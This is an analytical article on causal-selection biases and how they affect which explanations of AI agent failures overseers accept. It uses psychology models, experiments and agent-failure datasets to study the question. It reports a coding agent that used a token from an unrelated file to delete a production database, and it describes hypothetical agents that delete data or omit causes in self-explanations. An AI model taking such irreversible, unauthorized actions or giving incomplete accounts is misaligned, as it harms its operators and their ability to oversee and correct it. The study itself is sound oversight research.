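# How human causal-selection biases shape which explanations of AI behavior overseers accept

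## Why an explanation of AI behavior has to choose among causes

Causal selection is the habit of singling out one or a few of the factors that contributed to an outcome as "the cause". According to Quillien and Lucas's *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, philosophers have studied it since at least John Stuart Mill in 1843, and it matters in practical fields such as law and industrial safety. It also matters for artificial intelligence, because people who supervise AI systems often depend on explanations of what a system did, and any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the causes. If people favor certain kinds of cause for reasons unrelated to how the system works, they may accept an explanation because it names that kind of cause, whether or not it is accurate.

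Suppose a company maintains its software with a coding agent, a language model that runs commands and edits files on its own, and the agent deletes the live database that customers are using. The agent had standing permission to write to that database, as it does in 90% of its runs, and an employee had given it an ambiguous clean-up instruction, which happens in 10% of runs. Both were necessary, since the command would have failed without the permission and the agent would never have issued it without the ambiguity. Yet someone who asks why the database is gone will probably hear about only one of them. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social science publications and concluded that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from a very large number, and cognitive biases influence the choice.

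Something close to the invented case happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies. As Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* tells it, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the production database with a single call to the hosting company, Railway. Several explanations followed:

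- PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, pointed to an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards.
- Railway's account, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, mentions a token with far more access than the work required, an old interface that deleted at once with no undo, and the agent's own reading of its task.
- The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision".
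- The agent, when Crane asked it, wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying and had violated every principle it was given.

These accounts mostly describe different parts of the same events. A dispute over an outage at Amazon's cloud business looks similar. TechTarget relays a Financial Times report in which an anonymous source said that Amazon's Kiro agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Amazon also denied a second reported outage, which is a disagreement about facts. The disagreement about the first outage is harder to classify, because an agent's choice and misconfigured access controls can both be necessary for the same event.

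### Three questions about one deletion

It helps to separate what contributed to the deletion, which contributor people call the cause, and who is to blame.

A factor contributed to an outcome if intervening on it, which means changing it while holding the other factors fixed, changes the outcome. In an invented case, an agent deletes a database exactly when it has write permission and its instruction is ambiguous. When both conditions hold, removing either one while keeping the other prevents the deletion, so both pass the "but-for" test. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, call this notion of contribution "egalitarian" because it separates contributors from non-contributors without ranking them.

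The case has a conjunctive structure, meaning that the outcome occurs only if all the listed factors are present. In a disjunctive structure, any one of them is enough. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) lists this difference as one influence on people's causal judgments. Suppose a faulty nightly script had wiped the same database at the same moment as the agent. Neither would then pass the but-for test, because the other would have wiped it anyway. Philosophers usually repair the test by asking whether the agent's command would have mattered if the script had not run. It would have, so the command still counts as a contributor.

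With real agents, interventions take more work, partly because a language model may act differently each time it runs. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restore a simulated office environment to its exact state before a chosen step, substitute a different action, and let the same agent continue five times. They then replay the original action five times from the same point and subtract that success rate from the first, so that they don't mistake luck on a second try for an effect of the new action. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that nobody can tell from reading a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They want researchers to freeze a run partway through and alter only the history the agent sees. In the database case, that would mean rewording the instruction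 and leaving the permission alone.

Even a rerun can mislead if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored saved states that looked identical to the originals. With a simulated tool that failed at random 5% of the time, 9 of 24 restored states diverged from the live run. At a 20% failure rate, 20 of 24 did. The saved states had omitted the position of a random-number stream, and saving that too removed every divergence.

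Which contributor people call the cause depends on how people think. Quillien and Lucas use the example of a forest fire that starts when lightning strikes a dead tree. The fire needed both the lightning and the oxygen in the air, yet people say that the lightning caused it. One difference between the two is that oxygen is always there, while lightning is rare enough to violate a statistical norm, or what usually happens in that setting.

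In another version of the example, a camper lighting a stove during a fire ban takes the place of the lightning. The camper violates a prescriptive norm, which is what ought to happen under a moral rule, a policy or a standard of proper functioning. A contributing factor that violates either kind of norm is an abnormal cause. The two factors also differ in controllability, because the camper could have eaten a cold dinner and nobody could have redirected the lightning. Controllability is the degree to which an agent could have made a factor turn out otherwise.

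Harding and colleagues set out to explain why people tend to cite the abnormal cause in conjunctive structures and the normal cause in disjunctive ones. The database case is conjunctive, and its statistically abnormal factor is the ambiguous instruction. But if company policy forbids standing write permission for agents, the permission breaks a rule even though it is statistically normal, and it is no longer obvious which of the two factors people would cite.

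Blame is a separate question from causation. The employee who wrote the instruction contributed to the deletion, but may deserve no blame if nobody had mentioned that the agent could reach live data. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) asked participants to rate causation, blame and foreseeability separately for an AI system and its user. In its first study, the user set a harmless goal and the AI chose harmful means, and participants rated the AI higher on all three. When causation and blame ratings are both higher like this, it is hard to tell whether someone who says "the agent caused it" is describing a mechanism or assigning fault.

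### Explanations and the overseers who judge them

An overseer is a person or model that judges whether an explanation of an AI system's behavior is acceptable. One example is an engineer reading an incident report. Models already do closely related work. Canale and Soulis, for instance, had 13 models diagnose another agent's failed runs.

The explanation often comes from the system under review. A self-explanation is a model's own account, in words, of why it produced an output or took an action, such as the PocketOS agent's confession. Some researchers also count reasoning text, or chain of thought, which is the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. Unlike a confession written afterwards, text written before an action can influence it.

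*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a self-explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing readers find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reports what produced the model's behavior. The paper argues that self-explanations tend to be highly plausible but that their faithfulness is questionable. In the database case, "the instruction was ambiguous" and "the agent had write permission" are both true reports of something that mattered, so they are equally faithful, but readers may still find one much more convincing.

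Simulatability, a separate quality, is how well someone given an explanation can predict what the model does on other inputs. An incomplete explanation can lead to wrong predictions. Someone told only about the ambiguous instruction may expect another deletion the next time an instruction is unclear, even in a run where the agent has no write access.

Researchers also need a standard for scoring explanations. One such standard is human-labeled ground truth, which consists of human judgments that they treat as the correct answer. Annotators sometimes add a rationale, which is the part of the input, or a short text, that they give as the reason for a label.

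### Two places where selection could enter

People's selection of causes could affect oversight when annotators write the reference explanations, and again when readers accept or reject an explanation. The usual ways of measuring plausibility involve both. Herrewijnen and colleagues report that most studies either ask people to rate explanations or compare a model's explanations with human ones.

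The first entry point is easiest to see in Who&When, a dataset of failed runs by teams of language-model agents. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a mistake as decisive if correcting it, with all earlier steps unchanged, would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. But the experts who labeled the dataset used a different procedure. Three of them read the logs, under instructions to choose the single agent "directly responsible for this failure in your mind". If several agents had made mistakes, the experts were to choose the one whose mistake was most serious, and if none had made an obvious mistake, they were to choose one anyway.

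The definition is about which causes contributed, but the guidelines require annotators to select among them, and the word "responsible" comes close to assigning blame. The experts marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain, then discussed those labels until they agreed. If annotators labeled the database case this way and agreed that the instruction was the cause, an explanation that named the permission would count as wrong.

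Experts who label independently often disagree. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026), three experts marked every step they thought had helped cause a failure, across 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. The paper attributes the disagreement to different ideas of how a run should have gone. In its example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, and another thinks it is fine to start by writing code. This looks a lot like a disagreement about a prescriptive norm, but that is an interpretation, because the study did not vary norms to see whether the labels changed.

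Labels can also reflect how people built a dataset. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step of a run, without reading the run, matched 67% to 96% of the labels they tested. On failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replay, the same rule did little better than chance. Only 66 of the 596 failures in their own collection had such a step. For the others, their convention was to label the point where the agent gave up, so human causal selection cannot explain the pattern there. The result still shows that a method can match most of the labels while revealing very little about causes.

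Causal-selection biases can enter a second time when overseers judge a finished explanation. The PocketOS agent described its conduct almost entirely as broken rules, saying that it had guessed and had acted without being asked. Broken rules are abnormal causes in the prescriptive sense, and people would see them as controllable. The passage that Live Science quotes does not mention the token's excessive access or the missing undo function. If overseers favor abnormal and controllable causes, a confession like this should satisfy them whether or not the agent's disregard for its rules explains what it did. That is a prediction from psychology, but there is more direct evidence for a broader worry. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies in which people often found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

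### When selection counts as a bias

Choosing among causes is not necessarily a mistake. Harding and colleagues repeat an old example about a fatal road accident. The physician gives the cause of death as multiple haemorrhage, the barrister as the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes, and the civic planner as tall shrubbery at the turning. All four can be right, and each has an audience with a different decision to make.

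Harding and colleagues give a smaller, numerical example. A thatched house burns down during a drought, and the fire needed both. A neighbor, Bob, also has a thatched roof and wonders whether to replace it. He does not know whether such fires need thatch alone, drought alone, both, or either one, and considers the four equally likely. Replacing the roof is worth 0 to him. Keeping it is worth −1 if thatch plays any part in causing fires and +1 if it plays none. If Bob hears that the house burned down "because of the thatch", he can rule out drought alone, and the expected value of keeping the roof is −1. If he hears "because of the drought", he can rule out thatch alone, and the expected value is (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or about −0.33. Both answers are true and each eliminates one possibility, but the first gives him a much clearer reason to replace the roof.

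Quillien and Lucas describe a more general benefit of selecting among causes. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists think that people select causes that would produce the same effect in many other circumstances, which helps them intervene and predict. By this standard, oxygen is a poor choice as the cause of a fire, because it is present in many places where nothing burns.

An overseer deciding what to repair has good reason to prefer some causes over others. The same preference can interfere when an overseer is judging whether an explanation correctly reports what produced a model's behavior. In that task, causal selection counts as a bias if overseers' acceptance of an explanation depends on how normal or controllable the cited cause is, with the cause's effect on the model's behavior held equal.

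Researchers could use the database case to test whether normality affects which explanations overseers accept. They could show overseers one explanation that names the permission and another that names the instruction, and record how often they accept each. They could then swap the frequencies, so that write permission is rare and ambiguous instructions are common, and leave the run itself unchanged. If acceptance changes with the frequencies, it depends on normality. To test controllability, researchers would keep the frequencies fixed and vary only whether someone could have changed the factor. The same comparisons work for annotators, using their labels instead of overseers' verdicts.

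In the run that deleted the database, the ambiguous instruction and the write permission had the same effect, since removing either would have prevented the deletion. Averaged over all of the agent's runs, the ambiguous instruction has the larger effect, because the agent usually has write permission when an instruction is ambiguous, but instructions are seldom ambiguous when it has write permission. An overseer who prefers the rarer factor might be thinking of that average, so a fair test has to make clear that the question is about the single run.

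## Formal models of how people pick a cause

Psychologists and philosophers have written formulas that predict which contributing factor people will call the cause. Each formula scores every factor based on how normal the factors are and how they combine. In the invented database case, the ambiguous instruction and the write permission were both necessary for the deletion, but the formulas score them very differently and so predict which explanation people will prefer. The formulas come from research on dice games, office disputes and house fires, so using them to predict what overseers of AI systems will accept is an extrapolation.

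### Necessity and sufficiency

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, propose that people judge a cause by imagining other ways the situation could have gone, and that normal possibilities come to mind more often than abnormal ones. Their necessity-sufficiency model has four steps:

1. Imagine the factor as present or absent. The more normal its presence is, the more often people imagine it present.
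2. If it is absent, test whether it was necessary. Keep the other factors as they really were and check whether the outcome disappears.
3. If it is present, test whether it is sufficient. Let the other factors vary and check whether the outcome happens.
4. Repeat many times. The share of tests that the factor passes is its causal strength.

The tests treat the other factors differently because people don't seem to mind if a factor was necessary only in the actual circumstances, but they discount a factor that would have failed to produce the outcome in slightly different ones.

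In the database case, instructions are ambiguous in 10% of runs and the agent has write permission in 90%. This example assumes that the two are independent. To judge whether the ambiguous instruction caused the deletion, someone imagines 100 alternative runs. In 90 of them, the instruction is clear and the agent still has permission, as it actually did. The database is never deleted in these runs, so the instruction passes 90 tests of necessity. In the other 10 runs, the instruction is ambiguous and the permission varies. The agent has permission in 9 of these and deletes the database each time. The instruction therefore passes 99 of the 100 tests, for a strength of 0.99.

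The permission scores much lower, with a strength of 0.19. It is absent from only 10 of the 100 imagined runs and passes the necessity test in all 10. It is present in the other 90 but passes in only the 9 where the instruction is ambiguous, for a total of 19 passes. Someone who split the credit equally between two necessary factors would give each 0.5.

In general, write C for the factor in question, A for the other factor, and P for how normal each one is. Then:

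strength of C = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

In a conjunctive structure, C was certainly necessary, and it is sufficient whenever A is present. Necessity is therefore 1 and sufficiency is P(A), which gives:

strength of C = 1 − P(C) + P(C)P(A)

In a disjunctive structure where both factors were present, C was not necessary, because A would have been enough. C is always sufficient, though. Necessity is 0, sufficiency is 1, and the formula shrinks to:

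strength of C = P(C)

Now suppose either the ambiguous instruction or the write permission would have been enough alone. The frequencies stay the same, but the instruction's strength falls to 0.10 and the permission's rises to 0.90. People should switch from citing the rare factor to citing the common one. Experiments have found both preferences. Accounts based on blame have trouble explaining the switch, because they give no reason for a rule-breaker to seem less of a cause when either factor is enough. The explanation overseers prefer should also depend on how they think the factors combine. Two engineers who agree on every frequency could still favor different explanations if one has misunderstood the permission system.

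One factor's normality affects another's score only in the conjunctive case, because P(A) appears only in that formula. If only half of the agent's runs had write permission, the ambiguous instruction's strength would drop from 0.99 to 0.95, even though the instruction was the same.

In Icard and colleagues' model, P measures normality, which blends statistical and prescriptive norms. A company policy against standing write permission would therefore lower the permission's P without making the permission any rarer. If that P were 0.5, the permission's strength would be 0.55, still well below the instruction's 0.95. The permission becomes the stronger cause only if its P falls below the instruction's 0.1. Icard and colleagues deliberately leave open how people combine the two kinds of norm, so we cannot tell from their model whether a policy would lower P that far.

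They also leave the psychology partly untested. The formula could be right even if people never imagine long series of alternatives, and Icard and colleagues say that further work is needed to show that people really do sample this way. Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, calls the model's predictions impressive but asks why it weights the two tests as it does. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had earlier combined necessity and sufficiency with different weights. Pearl's version does not predict that, when either of two factors is enough to produce the outcome, a factor seems more of a cause the more normal it is.

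### Correlation across imagined runs

Quillien and Lucas defend a different calculation, the counterfactual effect size model. In this model, people also imagine alternatives, but instead of running separate tests, they estimate how much changing the factor would change the outcome on average across all the circumstances they imagine. In simple structures, where nothing influences both the factor and the outcome, this estimate equals the correlation between them, which here runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one.

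Take 100 ordinary runs of the agent. The instruction is ambiguous in 10, and 9 of those end in a deletion. None of the 90 runs with clear instructions does. Knowing whether the instruction was ambiguous therefore nearly settles whether the database survived, and the correlation is about 0.94. Knowing about the permission helps very little, since 81 of the 90 runs that have it end without a deletion. Its correlation is about 0.10. When two independent factors are both needed, the general formula is:

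correlation of C with the outcome = √[P(A)(1 − P(C)) / (1 − P(A)P(C))]

This version of the calculation treats the deletion as one run out of the agent's whole history. When people imagine how a particular event might have gone differently, they tend to stay closer to what happened. Quillien and Lucas therefore add a rule from earlier research on "what if" reasoning. For each factor, people copy what happened with probability s, and otherwise draw a new value according to how common each value is. A value of s = 0.73 best fitted their experiments. At that setting, people would imagine an ambiguous instruction 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 76%, of the time, and write permission about 97% of the time. The correlations become 0.95 for the instruction and 0.28 for the permission.

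The extra rule makes little difference in the database case, where the instruction ranks first at any value of s below 1, but it matters more with three factors. In one of Quillien and Lucas's games, a player draws a ball from each of three urns and wins with at least two colored balls. The chances of a colored ball are 5%, 50% and 95%. If all three draws succeed, the model with s at 0.73 gives the draws causal strengths of about 0.33, 0.46 and 0.19, so the 50% draw should look like the main cause. If only the 95% draw fails, people should mostly imagine games in which it fails, where the player needs both of the other draws to win. The 5% draw then scores 0.66 and the 50% draw 0.47. People's ratings changed in this way. A model that samples only from the general odds cannot predict the change, because those odds are the same in both cases.

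Woodward thinks there is a simpler explanation. When all three draws succeed, there are three winning pairs, and the most probable is the 50% draw with the 95% draw. People might settle on that pair and then pick its less probable member. When the 95% draw fails, only one winning pair is left, and its less probable member is the 5% draw. This gives the right answer both times without s, but it requires people to break the problem into pairs first, a step the necessity-sufficiency formula doesn't contain.

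The two formulas diverge more sharply when an outcome has more causes than it needs. Suppose that a deletion requires any three of four conditions, that two of the conditions hold in 10% of runs and two in 90%, and that all four held in the run being explained, so no single condition was necessary. The necessity-sufficiency model gives the common conditions higher scores, about 0.15 each against 0.08 for the rare ones. The correlation model, calculated across ordinary runs, gives the rare ones higher scores, about 0.62 against 0.13. Quillien and Lucas built a game with this structure, and people gave more credit to the rare draws. Incidents in which several safeguards fail together may resemble this case more than the two-factor one, and for them the correlation model is the better guide to people's judgments.

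### Averages and individuals

In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues gave these ideas a harder test. They taught 47 students about four hormones in mice. Hormone A usually produces B, and either B or C can produce D. The links were unreliable, as they would be in most real systems, and A acted on D only through B. For each of several mice, the students rated how much another hormone was responsible for D being present or absent. They also answered questions about probabilities and about what would have happened otherwise.

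Rehder and colleagues compared four accounts of how people generate alternatives, including the rule with s. All four then use correlation to score the causes, so the study shows how well a correlation model predicts people's ratings in a less tidy setting, but not whether it beats the necessity-sufficiency model. For the two best accounts, predicted and actual ratings of causes correlated at about 0.95 when averaged over students, and at 0.73 within individual students.

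Some of the errors had a pattern. When a mouse had all four hormones, people gave A more credit than the models predicted, even though A was two steps away from D. When a mouse had B but lacked both C and D, people blamed the missing C less than the models predicted. The students also differed a lot in how closely they stuck to what had really happened. The median value of s was 0.26, far below Quillien and Lucas's 0.73, and about a fifth of the students were best described by an account in which the actual event plays no role. With s at 0.26, the instruction in the database case scores 0.94 and the permission scores 0.19.

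The gap between 0.95 and 0.73 matters for human-labeled ground truth because a formula that predicts the average of a crowd may be considerably worse at predicting a panel of three experts, like the one that labeled Who&When. The extra credit for hormone A also suggests that correlation may understate how willing people are to accept explanations that reach back to training decisions, which affect an agent's actions only through several intermediate steps. However, the evidence for this is thin because it comes from one structure and 47 students.

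None of the formulas works well when one cause brings about an outcome before another can. If the agent deletes the database a few seconds before a faulty script would have, people would say that the agent did it, however often either one misbehaves. Woodward argues that such judgments involve no selection, because the script never got to contribute. The formulas also have trouble predicting how people explain why something did not happen. Woodward describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Icard in which moving balls had to get past barriers. When two balls were both needed and barriers stopped both, the necessity-sufficiency model predicted that people would cite the ball that was usually stopped, but they chose each ball about half the time. An overseer who asks why an agent left a database alone may likewise have no clear preference for the formulas to predict.

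### Citing the cause that helps a listener

Harding and colleagues trace the same preferences to conversation. In their communication model, a speaker chooses how to answer someone who asks why an event happened. The model starts with a literal listener, who rules out whatever the answer contradicts and then acts on what is left. The speaker scores each possible answer by how good an action it would lead this listener to take, minus a penalty if the answer is long or hard to follow, and gives the answer with the highest score. A more sophisticated listener can then reason about why the speaker chose that answer over others, and learn something from the choice.

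Speakers often don't know what the listener plans to do. For these cases, Harding and colleagues use a stand-in called the manipulation game. The listener faces a randomly drawn situation, chooses one factor to change, and scores a point if the change alters the outcome in either direction. A helpful speaker names the factor whose change most often alters the outcome.

In the database case, changing the instruction alters the outcome in the 90% of runs where the agent has write permission. Changing the permission alters it only in the 10% where the instruction is ambiguous, so the speaker should cite the instruction. If either factor alone were enough, changing the instruction would matter only in the 10% of runs without permission, while changing the permission would matter in the 90% with a clear instruction, so the speaker should cite the permission.

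| Way of scoring | Both needed: instruction | Both needed: permission | Either enough: instruction | Either enough: permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division of credit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Necessity-sufficiency | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Correlation across ordinary runs | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Correlation, staying close to the event (s = 0.73) | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
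| Manipulation game | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The prediction is the order of the scores within each row. The scores are not percentages of people, and a 0.9 in one row need not mean the same as a 0.9 in another. The psychological accounts agree on the order, so the database case cannot show which of them is right, but the prediction for overseers doesn't depend on which one is.

The two models differ in a way that a study of overseers could detect. In the manipulation game, the value of changing the instruction depends only on how common the permission is. If ambiguous instructions became more frequent, that value would stay at 0.9 while the value of changing the permission rose. In the necessity-sufficiency model, the instruction's strength would fall instead. The difference could be easier to detect if the study asked overseers to rate one explanation at a time rather than choose between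 two.

The communication model also predicts what people will infer from an explanation. Harding and colleagues give the example of Bob, who turns up late to meet Charlie and has also forgotten Charlie's birthday. Bob already knows that his lateness annoyed Charlie. But when a friend explains the annoyance by saying "because you were late", Bob learns that the forgotten birthday didn't matter, since the friend would have mentioned it if it had. Listeners can also infer what is normal. If they know that two factors were both needed and a speaker cites one, they can guess that the cited factor was the unusual one.

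These inferences are safe only if the speaker is well informed and trying to help, and Harding and colleagues assume both. An AI system explaining its own behavior may not meet either condition. The agent might write that it deleted the database because the instruction was ambiguous. An overseer who reads this as they would read a colleague's answer may conclude that the permission played no part, or that somebody has already checked it. But the agent may simply have omitted the permission, in which case the overseer has drawn a false conclusion from a true statement.

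### The case for selecting causes

Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, argue that the regular way people select causes is useful because it directs attention to factors worth changing. They argue that the criteria people use tend to lead them to suitable targets for change, and they give a different reason for each kind of norm. They do not claim that people consciously look for the best thing to change, or that the habit evolved for that purpose.

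Statistical norms affect which cause people pick because a remedy should work again. Suppose a journal sends a paper to a reviewer who rejects anything that uses the word "and" more than three times on a page. The author could have avoided rejection by getting a different reviewer or by writing without "and". Both would have worked this time, but only the first is sensible advice for the next paper. Calling the reviewer the cause directs attention to the remedy that would work in other cases too.

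Moral norms add a different consideration, that some remedies cause harm themselves. For example, a receptionist runs out of pens after an administrative assistant, who is allowed to take them, and a professor, who is not, each take one. Stopping either person would have prevented the shortage, but stopping the assistant would have inconvenienced someone who had done nothing wrong so that the professor could keep breaking the rule.

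To illustrate norms of proper functioning, Hitchcock and Knobe imagine a factory where Lauren is supposed to oil a machine and Jane is not. Lauren forgets and the machine breaks down. Jane could have oiled it, but she has other work, and if she covered for Lauren the two would have to check with each other every day. Getting Lauren to do her job restores an arrangement that somebody already designed to work.

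Some of this also applies to AI agents. A company that forbids standing write permission probably has good reasons for the rule, and when an explanation names the forbidden permission, the company can respond by enforcing a rule it already wants. Hitchcock and Knobe concede that the habit will not always lead people to the best remedy, but they think it is enough that it usually leads them to a good one.

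Woodward discusses another possible benefit, which he credits to the psychologist Patricia Cheng. When either of two diseases could explain a patient's symptoms and the doctor cannot tell which is present, the more common one is the better guess. People may treat disjunctive cases as diagnoses of this sort, which would explain why they favor the common factor. They might even handle conjunctive cases this way, by asking instead why databases usually survive. Clear instructions protect the database in 90% of runs and missing permissions in only 10%, so people would credit the survivals to clear instructions and blame the deletion on the lack of them.

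The diagnostic reasoning suits an overseer who doesn't know which factor was present, which must be common when the factors are inside a language model. If logs show that both were present, the frequencies provide no further information about what happened in that run, so the reasoning is no longer suitable.

### Where the case breaks down for AI systems

The argument is weakest for preventing a repeat, which is where an overseer needs it most. In the manipulation game, changing the instruction wins 90% of the time and changing the permission wins 10%, but a win can mean causing a deletion as well as preventing one. The instruction's 90% includes the 81% of runs in which the agent has permission and a clear instruction, so making the instruction ambiguous would destroy the database. In the remaining 9%, a clearer instruction would save it. Revoking the permission saves the database in the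 same 9% of runs, so the two factors are equally good targets for someone who only wants to prevent deletions.

Woodward makes the same point about fires. Someone who wants to start one should supply the rare ingredient, but someone who wants to prevent one can remove any ingredient. He also reports the reply that citing the rare factor is better for producing the outcome and no worse for preventing it. That is a fair defense of a habit that has to serve many purposes, though it gives a safety engineer no reason to prefer the explanation that names the instruction. But the habit does help with prevention when either factor alone is enough to cause the outcome. Revoking the permission would then prevent deletions in 81% of runs, while making every instruction clear would prevent them in only 1%.

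Whether a factor is worth changing also depends on more than its frequency. Woodward notes that lightning is rare but hard to do anything about. In the database case, an administrator can revoke a permission once, but getting every employee to write clear instructions takes continual effort.

The habit can also mislead overseers who are wrong about what is normal. Suppose an engineer has read the policy against standing write permission and believes that agents have it in only 2% of runs, when they have it in 90%. With the 2% figure, the necessity-sufficiency formula gives the permission a strength of 0.98 and the instruction 0.90, so it predicts that the engineer will prefer an explanation that names the permission. If the engineer then learns the true rate from the access logs, the preference should reverse, even though the facts of the deletion haven't changed.

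Overseers can correct a mistaken belief about permissions by checking access logs, but a mistaken belief about what is normal for a language model is harder to correct. A string that looks odd to a human reader may be common in the model's training data, and an ordinary-looking phrase may be what changed the output. If overseers judge normality by their own experience of language, they may accept an explanation that cites the odd string over one that cites the phrase. This is an inference from the formulas, and only an intervention on the prompt could show which explanation was right.

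Hitchcock and Knobe's point about proper functioning also applies unevenly. It works for the permission system around an agent, because engineers designed that system and know how it should behave, but nobody specified what each part of a trained network should do. When something inside the network looks abnormal, there may be no original design to restore, and making it look more normal might not repair anything.

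The most serious difficulty concerns factors that never change. Woodward's example is malnutrition, which weakens the immune system. A weakened immune system may not kill a person by itself, but it can in combination with any of a large number of infections. Malnutrition is more common than any particular infection, so the necessity-sufficiency model predicts that people will call the infection the cause of death. Doctors filling in death certificates will very likely do the same. Yet strengthening the patient's immune system would protect against all the infections, while preventing one infection would leave the patient exposed to the rest. Woodward knows of no experiments on what people choose in such cases, but he thinks they ought to choose malnutrition. He uses the example to argue that some habits of causal selection need reform.

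An agent's disposition could have the same role as malnutrition. Suppose that an agent always has write permission and tends to delete things whenever it gets stuck. Ten problems, including an expired password, can make it get stuck, and each occurs independently in 2% of runs. One day the password expires and the agent deletes a database. In the necessity-sufficiency model, the expired password has a strength of 1.00, because the disposition is always present and so the expired password is enough to cause the deletion. The disposition has a strength of 0.02. Even if an overseer groups all ten problems together as "getting stuck", the disposition's strength rises only to 0.18.

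Ranking the causes by how much fixing each one would help reverses the order. With all ten problems possible, the agent deletes something in about 18.3% of runs. If engineers stop passwords from expiring, that falls to about 16.6%. If they remove the disposition, it falls to zero. An overseer who accepts "the password had expired" therefore has a true explanation of the run but has learned very little about how to prevent the next deletion.

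The disposition fares even worse under the correlation model, because a factor present in every imagined run cannot correlate with anything and so gets no score. Woodward cites research by Cheng and Novick in which people did not count a factor as a cause if it was always present. But the result depends on which runs people imagine. An overseer who has only ever worked with one agent may find its disposition as hard to notice as oxygen. If the same overseer sees a different agent encounter the same expired password and stop to ask for help, the disposition is no longer constant and can get credit under all of the formulas.

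## Experiments on norms, abnormality and control

Psychologists have tested these formulas' predictions mostly with short stories. Participants, usually recruited online, read about two factors that contributed to an outcome and rate how far they agree that one of them caused it. The experiments show how strongly norms affect which cause people choose and when the preference reverses. They also bear on a dispute about why these effects occur, which matters for AI oversight because each explanation gives reason to distrust different human labels.

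### Broken rules

The story of the receptionist who runs out of pens, which Hitchcock and Knobe used to defend causal selection, comes from a 2008 experiment by Knobe and Fraser. In the full version, which Icard and colleagues retell, professors usually take pens despite repeated reminders that only assistants may. Participants tended to say that the professor had caused the problem. In 2015 Phillips and colleagues used a version in which both groups were allowed to take pens, and participants were significantly less inclined to say that the professor had caused the problem. Professors usually took pens in both versions, so the difference came from the rule.

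In 2009, Roxborough and Cumby tested a version in which the rules conflicted with what people usually did. Professors had always taken pens although the rules forbade it, and assistants had never taken them although the rules allowed it. It was therefore unusual for the assistant to take a pen, yet people still tended to say that the professor had caused the problem and the assistant had not.

The invented database case has the same structure if company policy forbids standing write permission. The necessity-sufficiency model does not determine which factor people would then cite, but the pen experiment suggests they would cite the permission, which is common but forbidden. However, the experiment used only one story, and its professor chose to take a pen, whereas a permission setting makes no choices.

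People also disagree about what the norms are. When Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong asked about abortion and euthanasia in 2008, participants with opposing moral views also made opposing causal judgments about the people who performed the acts. This is some evidence that the experts who labeled failed agent runs for In and colleagues disagreed about causes partly because they disagreed about how an agent should work.

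### How one person's violation affects another

In *Carter v. Towne* (1870), the defendant sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could find it, and the child found it and was injured. The court decided that the seller was not the cause of the injury, because the mother and aunt had been negligent. Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues use the case in *Causal Superseding* to introduce a more general pattern. When one person breaks a norm, another person's contribution can seem smaller, even though the second person has done nothing differently.

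One of their experiments resembles the database case. The 120 participants read about Billy and Suzy, who both log in to their company's central computer at 9 a.m. Nobody at the company knows that two simultaneous logins delete some of its emails. In one version, company policy lets both log in during the morning, and in the other it lets only Suzy. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each person caused the deletion. When both had permission, the average ratings were almost equal, at 3.97 for Billy and 4.12 for Suzy. When Billy broke the policy, his rating rose to 5.98 and Suzy's fell to 2.13.

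Both changes affect an annotator who has to name a single cause. Together they widened the gap between the two people's average ratings from about 0.15 points to 3.85, although the logins and their effect on the emails stayed the same. Averages can't show whom each participant would have chosen, but a 2014 study by Reuter and colleagues used similar stories and made participants choose. They picked the rule-breaker more often. The order in which the two people acted also affected the choice, which could matter for agent logs because they record events in sequence.

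Half of the participants in the login experiment read that the deleted emails contained dangerous viruses, so the outcome was good. Suzy's rating still fell, from 4.27 to 2.90, when Billy broke the policy. This drop is hard to explain as an attempt to excuse Suzy, because there was no harm to excuse her for.

Kominsky and colleagues then varied how the factors combined. In one experiment, 240 people read a story in which a boss tells Suzy to arrive at nine and, depending on the version, tells Billy to arrive then too or to stay away. Both arrive and set off a motion detector, which responds either to more than one person or to anyone, again depending on the version. In another experiment, 120 people read about Alex, who flips a coin and rolls two dice in a board game. To win, Alex needs both heads and a high enough total or, in other versions, just one of the two. The total has to be above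 either 2 (very likely) or 11 (very unlikely). Alex always gets heads and a 12, and participants rated whether Alex won because of the coin.

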